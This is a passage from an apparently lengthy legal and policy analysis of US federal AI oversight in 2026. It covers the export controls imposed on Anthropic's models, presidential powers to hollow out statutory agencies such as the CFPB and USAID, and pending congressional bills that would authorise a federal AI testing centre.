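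No court ruled on any of this, so the same legal questions would be open if Commerce sent a similar letter again. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23. On June 26 Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Legion then dropped its suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

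### Whether this amounts to licensing without a statute

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

Commentators from different political camps concluded that the result was a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank generally friendly to the technology industry, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and added that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from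 a liberal think tank, argued that the export controls had turned a voluntary programme into one that companies dared not refuse. It also warned that, without public rules, an administration could play favourites. It could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

It helps to separate what happened to the two companies:

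| Action | Law the government relied on | What it could require |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under Biden's order, 2023–24 | Defense Production Act | Reports, with penalties for refusing |
| CAISI's testing agreements, since 2024 | NIST's research powers | Only what the company has agreed to |
| Order of June 2, 2026 | No specific statute | Nothing from companies |
| Letter to Anthropic, June 12, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | A licence before any foreign person used the models |
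| Request to OpenAI, June 2026 | None publicly cited | Nothing, but OpenAI limited its release |

Anthropic faced a licence requirement, and Commerce cited a statute for it. The complaint is that Congress never gave Commerce this power in that statute. OpenAI faced only a request. It is hard to know how far fear explains its answer, because OpenAI has also said that it wants mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, and Just Security argues that the leading companies gain from a scheme that marks them as the government's partners.

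The best evidence of pressure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls. At a House hearing in July, a member asked him how the government could make the next company come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process (S&P Global, 2026). On that account, the voluntary programme has no statute of its own and depends on a threat to use another one in a way that no court has approved.

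The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* reads the order more favourably. It accepts that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it argues that the government's new benchmark could support a mandatory system that Congress or a later president might want. This is a fair point about the technical work, because a law cannot sensibly regulate a dangerous capability that nobody can measure.

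### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration's defenders can point to the problem it faced in June. According to public reports, an American company had warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. People who did so could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models. But if the government was right about the danger, a normal rulemaking would have left the models available to anyone in the world for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had already asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed.

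Kessler told the House that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licences. This makes the letter quick to issue, but it also excluded the officials most likely to ask whether a worldwide restriction was necessary.

Secrecy also has a decent justification, since it keeps useful details from attackers and stops developers from training their models to pass the exact test questions. Courts often defer to the executive on such matters. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* describes an appeals court's refusal to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a security risk, in a separate dispute over military use of its models. The court did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict". But in August a federal trial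 court ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case, finding that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping a fair process.

These reasons support secrecy for the test questions much more than for the rules. A company can learn that it must submit a model above a certain capability, wait up to 30 days and meet a given security standard without learning anything useful to a hacker. A statute could also allow fast action by letting an official restrict a model at once and justify the decision afterwards. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar, but it wants Congress to provide a temporary power of this kind, with disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic took a similar position in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments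 under a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

### The Super Intelligence Force

Whether a body's mandate is legitimate is a separate question from whether its actions are lawful. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in a social media post. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that Clayton would lead the force and answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The force is to coordinate federal work on AI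 and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others.

The Associated Press story mentions no executive order or statute behind the force, no budget and no power over companies. A president doesn't need any of these to ask his own officials to meet and advise him, so the force can lawfully exist based on a post. The post gives it no power to make a company do anything, but its members keep the powers of their own offices. Bessent can use the Treasury's, for instance, and the Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company for deceiving consumers.

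Funding is harder, because a provision that Congress repeats in its annual spending acts bars agencies from jointly financing a council or similar group unless a statute specifically allows it. Members can attend on their ordinary salaries, and one agency may be able to lend staff, but a large permanent office would probably need Congress's help. The law that requires federal advisory committees to hold open meetings does not apply to a group made up entirely of federal officials, so the task force can work in private.

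One argument for the task force's legitimacy is that voters elected Trump and Vance, and the president is answerable for what the group does in a way that a technical agency's director is not. The Senate also confirmed most of the other members to their main jobs. But Clayton's confirmation hearing in July was for the job of running the intelligence agencies, and senators could not have questioned him about an AI task force that Trump announced in October. Congress has not voted on the task force's purpose, its membership or the limits on what it may do.

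Congress did not vote to create Biden's White House AI Council either, but a section of a published executive order listed its members and its job. Anyone could cite that text to argue that the council was exceeding its role. A social media post provides much less basis for such a complaint. It is unclear how much the force has done since October, and no law requires it to tell Congress.

### What the renaming order could change

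Five days before announcing the force, Trump signed the White House's order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary and led to CAISI's third name. No statute prevented the renaming, because Congress had never named the centre.

The order could not amend the US Code. The law that sets NIST's duties still refers to artificial intelligence, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office and the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee keep the names that Congress gave them. The legal definition of artificial intelligence, which Congress wrote in the January 2021 law, also remains unchanged. It describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition matters more than the names because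 a president who could change it by order could widen or narrow every duty that depends on it. "Super intelligence" in its usual sense would cover far fewer systems, perhaps none that exist today.

In a similar case, Trump ordered the Defense Department in September 2025 to use the name Department of War. The Congressional Research Service still calls it the Department of Defense and describes the new name as a "secondary designation". The new name appears on signs and websites and in later executive orders, but the department's legal powers are still those Congress gave the Department of Defense.

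### Standing that does not come from law

CAISI's experience with companies suggests that a federal body's practical standing depends only loosely on its power to compel them or on congressional approval of its mandate. Leading developers signed agreements with CAISI although it had neither. They had their own reasons to sign, since a government tester can bring classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that a company lacks, and a company that has shared its model can tell customers and critics that it cooperated.

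The events of June may have weakened the second reason. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says that the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Commerce then effectively forced the model offline within days. If a favourable review offers no protection, companies have less reason to accept the work and risk of a review. Companies may instead have concluded that they should cooperate sooner and more fully, which better fits OpenAI's behaviour two weeks later.

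Kessler's testimony suggests that CAISI may have had more influence on the decision than the earlier evidence indicated. He said that the restriction followed the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call", and he identified CAISI as the body that does this kind of assessment for Commerce. Transformer, citing people close to the events, reported that the decision depended on senior officials with access to the president. Kessler had an obvious interest in making the decision look technical, and he did not say what CAISI had concluded. The two accounts could both be true if CAISI supplied a finding and others decided how to act on it. Any such finding is not public, so outsiders cannot check.

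Foreign governments have less reason than American companies to cooperate with a White House programme. The letter of June 12 cut off every foreign user, including allied governments, and the first models restored went to organisations in the United States. Developers have so far given British testers early access to their models. If the unpublished framework also restricts what companies may share abroad, those testers could lose access to the models that most need a second evaluation.

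### What Congress would gain from a statute

Congress can already question the administration. Several senators wrote to it about the August framework, and the House hearing in July revealed more about the Anthropic letter than Commerce had volunteered. Kessler was there to defend his bureau's budget, which included a request for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million, and members of both parties pressed him. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

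When asked about the technical assessment, however, Kessler could refer the questions to CAISI. No statute describes what the centre must assess or whom it must tell. Congress could fix this by passing a law that requires a report within a set time whenever the government restricts a model, with a classified version for the relevant committees. An administration can ignore a senator's letter without consequence, but missing a statutory deadline breaks the law, which members of its own party find harder to excuse.

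A statute could also let the NSA write the hacking tests while a different body applied them, or require published criteria for trusted partners. The law would define these duties, and the next president could not change them by signing a new order.

A statute would also give courts a stronger basis for review. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, a court can set aside a final agency action that exceeds the agency's authority or that the agency has not reasonably explained. The Act does not cover the president's own decisions, which is one practical difference between giving a power to an agency and keeping it in the White House. A clear grant of power would also help the government, because under the major questions doctrine the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic and political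 importance. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that if courts apply the doctrine to AI, only a statute could support a lasting system of model review. It proposes an agency that could restrict a model only on an independently validated finding, with orders that lapse if the government misses its deadlines.

The export controls on Anthropic show that a statute does not guarantee court review. When Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, it exempted most decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on court review. That left Legion with narrower arguments, such as that Commerce had exceeded its powers altogether. Congress wrote the exemption with sensitive exports in mind, before anyone had used the law to take a commercial AI model away from its American customers.

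## What a president can do to an agency that Congress created

Only Congress can abolish an agency that it established by law, but the Trump administration has shown since January 2025 that a president can shrink such an agency or stop its work without abolishing it. By the end of July 2025, the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, had stopped running programmes. The Department of Education had lost about half its staff, and a White House pandemic office that Congress had required was nearly empty. Only the courts had prevented mass layoffs at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders. Congress had provided for all four in statute and had repealed none of those laws.

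An administration can hollow out a body by leaving it legally in place while removing its staff, money or work. It can withhold money, dismiss the leaders, leave posts vacant, lay off staff, move work to other agencies, cancel contracts or narrow the mission. The law restrains some of these methods much better than others.

### Dismissing the leaders

A president can dismiss the head of an ordinary department for any reason. But for about ninety years, Congress could give members of some agencies removal protection, a legal limit on the grounds for dismissing them.

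In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, it upheld a limit on dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the commission, although the law allowed this only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court considered the commission's work partly judicial and partly legislative, and therefore outside the president's control. Congress wrote similar limits for dozens of other boards and commissions.

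The Court later came to doubt this reasoning. In 1988 it said the FTC's powers would now be considered executive, at least to some degree. According to Ballotpedia, the Court struck down removal protections for officials at the CFPB in 2020 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency in 2021, but did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor*.

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, six of the nine justices held that the FTC's removal protection violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives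 the executive power to one president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding removal protection for its governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a department head. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, predicted "chaos" as agencies and lower courts tried to work out what the decision covers.

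The decision changes very little for CAISI. The Commerce Secretary appoints its director, and no law limits the grounds for dismissal. The White House removed Collin Burns after four days in April, two months before the Court ruled. Congress could try to protect the post. The Court had twice allowed limits on the removal of certain inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on those precedents. Even a protected director would depend for staff and money on a Secretary whom the president can dismiss at will.

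The decision matters much more to proposals for an independent AI commission. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license companies developing advanced AI. Before *Slaughter*, Congress could have modelled such a body on the FTC. Now the president could probably remove its members at will, because the Court treats making binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies as executive work. A president could then dismiss a commissioner for refusing a licence to a favoured company. The Federal Reserve's exception would help little, because it rests on a tradition going back to the national banks of the 1790s and early 1800s.

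The Court accepted that some offices may carry no executive power. A commission that only tested models and published the results might therefore still have members protected from removal, though *Slaughter* does not settle this. If so, Congress would have to choose between giving a commission power over companies and making it independent of the president.

The Congressional Research Service lists other options for limiting a president's influence over a commission, including Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a supermajority vote. But a minimum can let a president stop a commission from making decisions by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's dismissal of Gwynne Wilcox had left it with too few members. Lewis's finding that commissions with a party-balance rule tended to last longer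 deserves less weight now, because the data end in 1997, when *Humphrey's Executor* still protected many commissioners.

### Leaving posts vacant

In December 2022 Congress established the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in the White House to advise the president and coordinate the agencies that respond to outbreaks. The law requires the office to give Congress a review of the country's preparedness every two years. President Biden opened it in 2023 with Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, as director, and it had about twenty staff. In 2025 President Trump left it nearly empty. Gerald Parker, who had handled biosecurity at the White House, resigned that July.

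The statute established the office by name, put a director in charge and assigned duties, which is everything that supporters of an AI centre usually ask for. But the president appoints the director, and it is hard to see who could sue him for failing to appoint one. A plaintiff must have personally suffered an injury that a court can remedy, and the harm from a lack of advice about a future pandemic is spread across the whole population. Congress can ask questions or withhold money from something else the president wants, but neither step fills the post.

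For posts that need Senate confirmation, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long an acting official can serve, usually to 210 days. A president can easily extend that time by nominating someone, because the acting official can stay while the nomination is pending and a failed nomination starts a new period. In November 2025 Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, a budget official with no background in consumer protection, to lead the CFPB. The Senate returned the nomination on January 3, 2026 without acting on it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Senate sends Levenbach nomination to be CFPB director back to president* (2026), the return allowed Russell Vought, the White House budget director, to remain the bureau's acting head until August 1. Many observers thought the purpose of the nomination was to keep Vought in the post.

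In June Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a former deputy director of the bureau and a much more conventional choice. A Senate committee approved him on a party-line vote on September 17 (Williams, *CFPB director-designate Brian Johnson clears Senate Banking*, 2026). The full Senate had not confirmed him by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged senators to do so (*Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director*, 2026). The bureau has had no confirmed director since Trump dismissed the last one in February 2025.

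If an official who is serving unlawfully punishes a company, the company can challenge the decision in court. But the Vacancies Act doesn't cover posts that need no Senate confirmation, such as the CAISI director's, so Arvind Raman could remain acting head of the centre indefinitely.

### Laying off the staff

Under civil service law, an agency that lays people off must rank employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance, and must normally give them sixty days' notice. These rules protect individuals from unfair selection, but they set no minimum size for the agency. A challenge to the scale of the layoffs therefore has to argue that too few people remain to do what the agency's own statute requires. Courts considered that argument in two large cases and reached very different results.

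The Department of Education announced in March 2025 that it would cut about half its workforce. Twenty-one states, two school districts and five unions sued, according to Nonprofit Issues' *First Circuit denies stay of DOE injunction*. On May 22, Judge Myong Joun of the federal district court in Massachusetts ordered the department to reinstate the dismissed staff. He found that the cuts had made it "effectively impossible" for the department to carry out its statutory duties, according to WTOP's *The Dismantling of the Education Department* (2025). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Somerville Public Schools v. Trump* notes that the order also barred the department from transferring student loans and special education elsewhere.

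An appeals court refused to pause the order, but the Supreme Court paused it on July 14 without explaining why. Roll Call's *Justices allow mass layoffs at Education Department* (2025) quotes Sotomayor's dissent, which argued that the majority had let a president "repeal statutes by firing all those necessary to carry them out". The Court's decision applied only while the case continued, but it allowed the layoffs to go ahead, and staff who leave for other jobs may not return if the department eventually loses.

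In a separate case, Joun had ordered the department to reinstate staff in its civil rights office, which investigates discrimination in schools. Education Week (2025) reported that an appeals court sided with the administration in that case, largely because of the Supreme Court's July order.

The CFPB's staff have done better in court. In February 2025 Vought told them to stop nearly all work, and their union sued. In March Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the federal district court in Washington found that the administration was probably trying to eliminate an agency required by statute. Her preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the case is decided, barred mass layoffs and the destruction of records.

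The case has been on appeal almost ever since. On August 15, 2025, two of three appeals judges ruled against the union. They thought it had wrongly combined many separate decisions into one supposed shutdown plan (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). They also ruled that claims about lost jobs must go through the civil service appeals system (Mealey's, *En Banc Rehearing Granted After Split D.C. Circuit Rules On CFPB Firings*, 2026). In December the full appeals court vacated that ruling, which would have let Vought dismiss up to 90% of the staff (Bloomberg Government, *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB*, 2025).

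The administration then made a more moderate plan, described in Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit sends CFPB restructuring dispute back to district court* (2026). The bureau had already shrunk from about 1,723 employees to about 1,174, and the new plan would keep 556. In June 2026 the full appeals court asked Jackson to decide whether this plan justified changing the injunction, but both sides soon agreed to wait for a confirmed director. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB and NTEU jointly seek and obtain stay of litigation* (2026) reports that Jackson approved the pause on July 10 and told them to report back on January 4, 2027 if there was still no director. The government has agreed to obey the injunction until then, according to the *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay* (2026).

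The two cases probably turned out differently partly because Vought first tried to remove nearly everyone at the CFPB, while the Education Department kept half its staff and promised to continue all the programmes required by law. Luck may also have mattered, since the Supreme Court intervened in the Education case within two months and nobody knows whether it would have treated the CFPB's injunction the same way. The lower courts have not yet finally decided how far a president can shrink an agency that Congress created.

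Even a successful injunction against layoffs cannot stop an agency from shrinking through attrition. The bureau lost almost a third of its staff without completing a mass layoff, because people resigned or retired and it did not replace them all.

The appeals system is also less independent than Congress intended. Federal employees who challenge a layoff usually go to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which for several months in 2025 had too few members to decide appeals. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss its members at will.

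### Moving the work elsewhere

An administration can transfer an agency's work without changing its staff or budget. In November 2025 the Education Department signed six agreements that moved programmes to four other agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Education Department announces significant downsizing with six interagency agreements*. Federal agencies often use such agreements to buy services from each other, such as payroll processing.

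The National Education Association, a teachers' union, argued that these agreements went much further. It said that education statutes assign the programmes to the Education Department by name, so only Congress can reassign them (NEA, 2025). This resembles the reasoning in *Halverson*, the 1997 Coast Guard case. The department can reply that it remains legally in charge and only pays others to help, but that reply gets weaker as the staff meant to supervise the work also move away.

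Congress then tried to restrict the transfers through the budget. Early in 2026 it gave the Education Department $79 billion, although the president had proposed a $12 billion cut. Federal News Network's *Congress fully funded Education Dept, but it's moving ahead with reassigning employees* (2026) reports that the spending law barred agencies from using funds to relocate offices or staff or to reorganise programmes. The department had described the reassignments as temporary, and it went ahead with them anyway. By June it was moving more work out while also hiring staff, according to Oyer (2026).

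States, school districts and unions can challenge a transfer if it delays their money or harms their members. If nobody stops the transfers, they may last beyond this presidency. Frederick Hess of the conservative American Enterprise Institute told the Washington Examiner (*Education Department shifts key responsibilities out of agency*) that a Democratic successor would have to spend a lot of time and energy moving people back.

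A small testing centre would be easier to empty by reassigning staff than a department would. Three senior officials were reportedly told to move to the White House, and three would be a large part of CAISI's leadership. If the statute establishing the centre didn't assign it the testing, opponents would have little to object to.

### Cancelling contracts

USAID began with an order by President Kennedy in 1961, and Congress recognised it by law as an agency in its own right in 1998. It employed more than 10,000 people worldwide, but contractors and charities did most of the field work. An administration could therefore stop most of that work without dismissing any civil servants.

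Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid on his first day back in office. In early February 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting head of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and officials put most of its staff on leave. On March 10 Rubio announced that the administration was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes, or about 5,200 contracts, and that the State Department would run the remaining thousand or so. Later that month the department told staff that it would eliminate every position not required by statute. On July 1 USAID stopped running aid programmes.

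Courts intervened several times but did not save USAID. In March 2025 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to leave in place an order requiring the government to pay roughly $2 billion for work that aid groups had already done. That month Judge Theodore Chuang of the federal district court in Maryland found that officials had probably violated the Constitution in the way they dismantled the agency, but an appeals court soon paused his order. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington had already ruled against employee unions, deciding that their members' complaints probably belonged in the employment appeals system.

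Contract law explains much of this outcome. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience if it pays the contractor's costs, and a contractor who thinks the cancellation broke the contract can sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), the Supreme Court indicated that disputes over cancelled grants probably belong there too. That court can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to restart a programme, so a charity might recover what it spent on a clinic and still be unable to reopen it.

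CAISI's exposure is smaller but real, since much of the increase it requested for 2027 would pay for research contracts and outside services.

### Narrowing the mission

An agency can keep its staff and still stop doing its most important work. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought's Exit* reports that the bureau has largely halted enforcement, dropped dozens of cases and sharply reduced its examinations of financial companies. In June 2026, *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson to be agency's next permanent* (Sweet, 2026) described the bureau as largely inoperable since Trump's return. The injunction, in force for most of that time, kept people employed and complaint lines open but did not make the leadership bring cases.

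Courts can rarely force an agency to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the decision not to enforce is normally the agency's alone, because it has to choose where to spend limited resources. A borrower cheated by a lender, for example, usually cannot sue the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for ignoring the lender. The same freedom would let an AI testing centre examine only foreign models, or only the risks that interest the White House, unless its statute specified what it had to test.

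An agency can also become more forceful as it shrinks. Brookings' *FAQs checking in on the Department of Education* points out that the department is in some ways more active and influential than ever. It has lost half its staff but has withheld federal funds from educational institutions. A president may therefore prefer to redirect an agency rather than disable it, and its statutory powers then make it more useful to him.

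### What the statutes secured

The four cases suggest that a statute does not make an agency safe. But the agencies fared so differently that the cases do not show a statute is worthless.

| Agency | Staff | What the courts did | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID (1998 law) | More than 10,000 before 2025; the administration planned to cut all but legally required posts | Enforced payment for finished work, but did not stop the closure | Stopped running programmes on July 1, 2025 |
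| Department of Education (1979 law) | About 4,000, cut to about 2,000 | Blocked layoffs from May 22 to July 14, 2025 | Still runs student aid; moving other work out in June 2026 |
| CFPB (2010 law) | About 1,723, down to 1,174; a plan to keep 556 is on hold | Blocked mass layoffs; the injunction dates from March 2025 | Awaiting a confirmed director in December 2026 |
| White House pandemic office (2022 law) | About 20, then almost none | Gave no order to refill it in 2025 | Nearly empty in 2025 |

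The statutes gave Judges Joun and Jackson a reason to intervene. Both relied on the argument that officials may not make it impossible to do what Congress has required, an argument nobody could make for CAISI.

They also preserved some minimum functions. The Education Department still manages student loans and financial aid, and it promised to continue its statutory programmes even while cutting half its staff. The law requires the CFPB to have a toll-free telephone number, a website and a database for consumer complaints, and Jackson's injunction repeated those requirements almost word for word. The statute also protected the bureau's funding by letting it draw money from the Federal Reserve instead of waiting for an annual appropriation. When the administration tried to let the money run out, a judge ruled that it could not. The bureau received $145 million in January 2026 (Law360, *National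 Treasury Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*). By September, three judges had found the attempt unlawful (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*).

Congress also remained a threat to the CFPB. It cut the agency's funding cap from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for rising costs, which no president could lawfully have done alone.

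Delay mattered most at the CFPB, where the injunction is now more than twenty months old. The delay forced the administration to replace a plan to remove about 90% of the staff with one that would keep 556 people, and it gave the Senate time to consider a director who might choose differently. At the Education Department, the injunction lasted less than eight weeks, but Education Week reported at the time that it made officials pause several agreements to move work elsewhere.

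The statutes also left behind offices that exist in law but have no staff, like the Office of Technology Assessment. A later president could restaff the pandemic office without a new law, but its expertise would have to be rebuilt. A testing centre left empty would need to find scientists again, regain companies' trust and rebuild its methods for models several generations newer than the last ones it had studied. For a centre of a few dozen people in a fast-moving field, a year without staff could do most of the damage of abolition.

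### Drafting that a court can enforce

Whether a court can enforce an agency's duties depends heavily on how Congress words them. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can compel an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case is *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A statute said that the Bureau of Land Management "shall" manage certain land so as not to harm its suitability as wilderness, and environmental groups sued because the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that judges can compel only a specific action that the law requires, and this duty, though mandatory, left the bureau to decide how to meet it.

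The word "shall" is therefore not enough to make a duty enforceable, and NIST's existing duties to "support" AI work have the same weakness as the wilderness duty. A law that says a testing centre "shall publish an evaluation within 90 days" gives a judge something definite to order. The Court explained in *Norton* that a judge can enforce a deadline but cannot dictate the content when the law leaves that to the agency, so the centre could comply by publishing a thin evaluation.

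A statute constrains an official least when its wording leaves the decision to that official's judgment. The law at issue in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) let the director of the Central Intelligence Agency dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable". The Supreme Court held that judges could not review such a dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the test was what the director thought. The phrase "as the Secretary determines appropriate" can similarly weaken a duty that otherwise looks firm.

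These illustrative clauses for a testing centre run roughly from the easiest to enforce to the hardest:

| Illustrative wording | What a court could probably do |
|---|---|
| "The Centre shall publish an evaluation of each covered model within 90 days of its release" | Order a late evaluation, but not decide what it finds |
| "The Centre shall employ at least 40 full-time technical staff" | Count the staff and order hiring, if Congress has provided the money |
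| "There is established a Centre" | Stop a formal abolition, but not make the centre do much |
| "The Centre shall support research on AI safety" | Very little, unless the centre does nothing at all |
| "The Centre shall evaluate such models as the Secretary determines appropriate" | Almost nothing |
| "The Centre may evaluate models" | Nothing if it chooses not to |

Strict wording has drawbacks. A fixed list of tests would be out of date within a year or two, and a minimum staffing level can keep a poor team in place. A 90-day deadline might make the centre rush a difficult evaluation. Congress can avoid some of these problems by requiring the centre to test and report while letting its scientists choose the methods.

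Someone also has to be able to sue. Education cuts hurt states and school districts that were expecting money, but a missed AI evaluation may not injure anyone in particular. If the law only requires a report to Congress, individual members usually cannot sue when it is not delivered. A duty to publish is more likely to be enforceable. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information about a political group because the law entitled the public to it. Researchers or companies that needed a missing evaluation might have a similar claim, though the Court has since become stricter about what counts as an injury.

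Congress would make a testing centre's duties easier to enforce by keeping it in a department rather than the White House, because courts have held that the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover White House units whose only job is to advise the president.

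## The bills to authorise a federal AI centre, compared

None of the main bills before Congress in 2026 would require CAISI to publish an evaluation by a fixed date, the kind of duty a court could most easily enforce. S. 3952, a Senate bill, would establish the centre in law with no end date. H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would require it to test American models as well as foreign ones. A House draft called the Great American AI Act would let it collect fees from AI companies. Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

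### Two bills that died in 2024

In April 2024 Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act with fellow Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The bill would have established the AI Safety Institute in law, within NIST and under its existing name. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July. In September the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would also have established a centre at NIST, but under a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

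Neither house held a floor vote on its own bill, so explaining why the bills failed is partly guesswork. The committees had produced different texts late in a two-year Congress and had not reconciled them. In November 2024, Republicans won the White House and both houses on a platform that promised to repeal Biden's AI order. Republicans who liked government testing had little reason to write a Biden-era institute into law weeks before the new president could say what he wanted. The last realistic chance was the annual defence bill, which Congress passed in December without the institute. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

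The 2026 bills are successors to these two. The same four senators sponsor S. 3952, with Young, an Indiana Republican, now the lead sponsor. Section 2 of Obernolte's H.R. 9363 still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability".

### The main texts of 2026

Obernolte is involved in three of the four texts below, which overlap but do not form a coherent package. H.R. 9363 covers only the centre. The Great American AI Act draft combines the centre with rules for AI developers and limits on state laws. The FRONTIER Act contains a stricter version of that draft's rules for developers but omits the centre.

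| | S. 3952 | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department, place unspecified | Commerce Department |
| Head | No separate post; NIST's director has the duties | Director, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Director, appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Under Secretary for AI Security, appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
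| Main duties | Voluntary guidelines, metrics and best practices | Tests of American and adversary systems; voluntary agreements with developers | Tests and guidelines; licensing of private auditors | Rules for developers' risk plans; licensing of auditors; incident reports |
| Regulatory power | None added | None | Over auditors and fees | Binding rules; the Secretary can suspend a model |
| Hiring | Wider authority to hire technical experts | Up to 15 specially paid experts | Specially paid experts, no cap | Nothing special |
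| Money | No sum in the centre's section | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum; a registration fee |
| Publication | Optional, in aggregated form | Optional | Summaries of audit findings required | Developers publish reports; the Secretary publishes final orders |
| End date | None for the centre | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None |
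| Preemption of state law | None | None | Laws aimed at model development, for three years | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
| Status | Introduced February 2026, referred to committee | Through committee in June 2026, not law | Not introduced | Introduced July 2026, not law |

Representative Ted Lieu of California, who co-led the House's 2024 AI task force with Obernolte, has his own bill, the American Leadership in AI Act. Congress has not passed it either.

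### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

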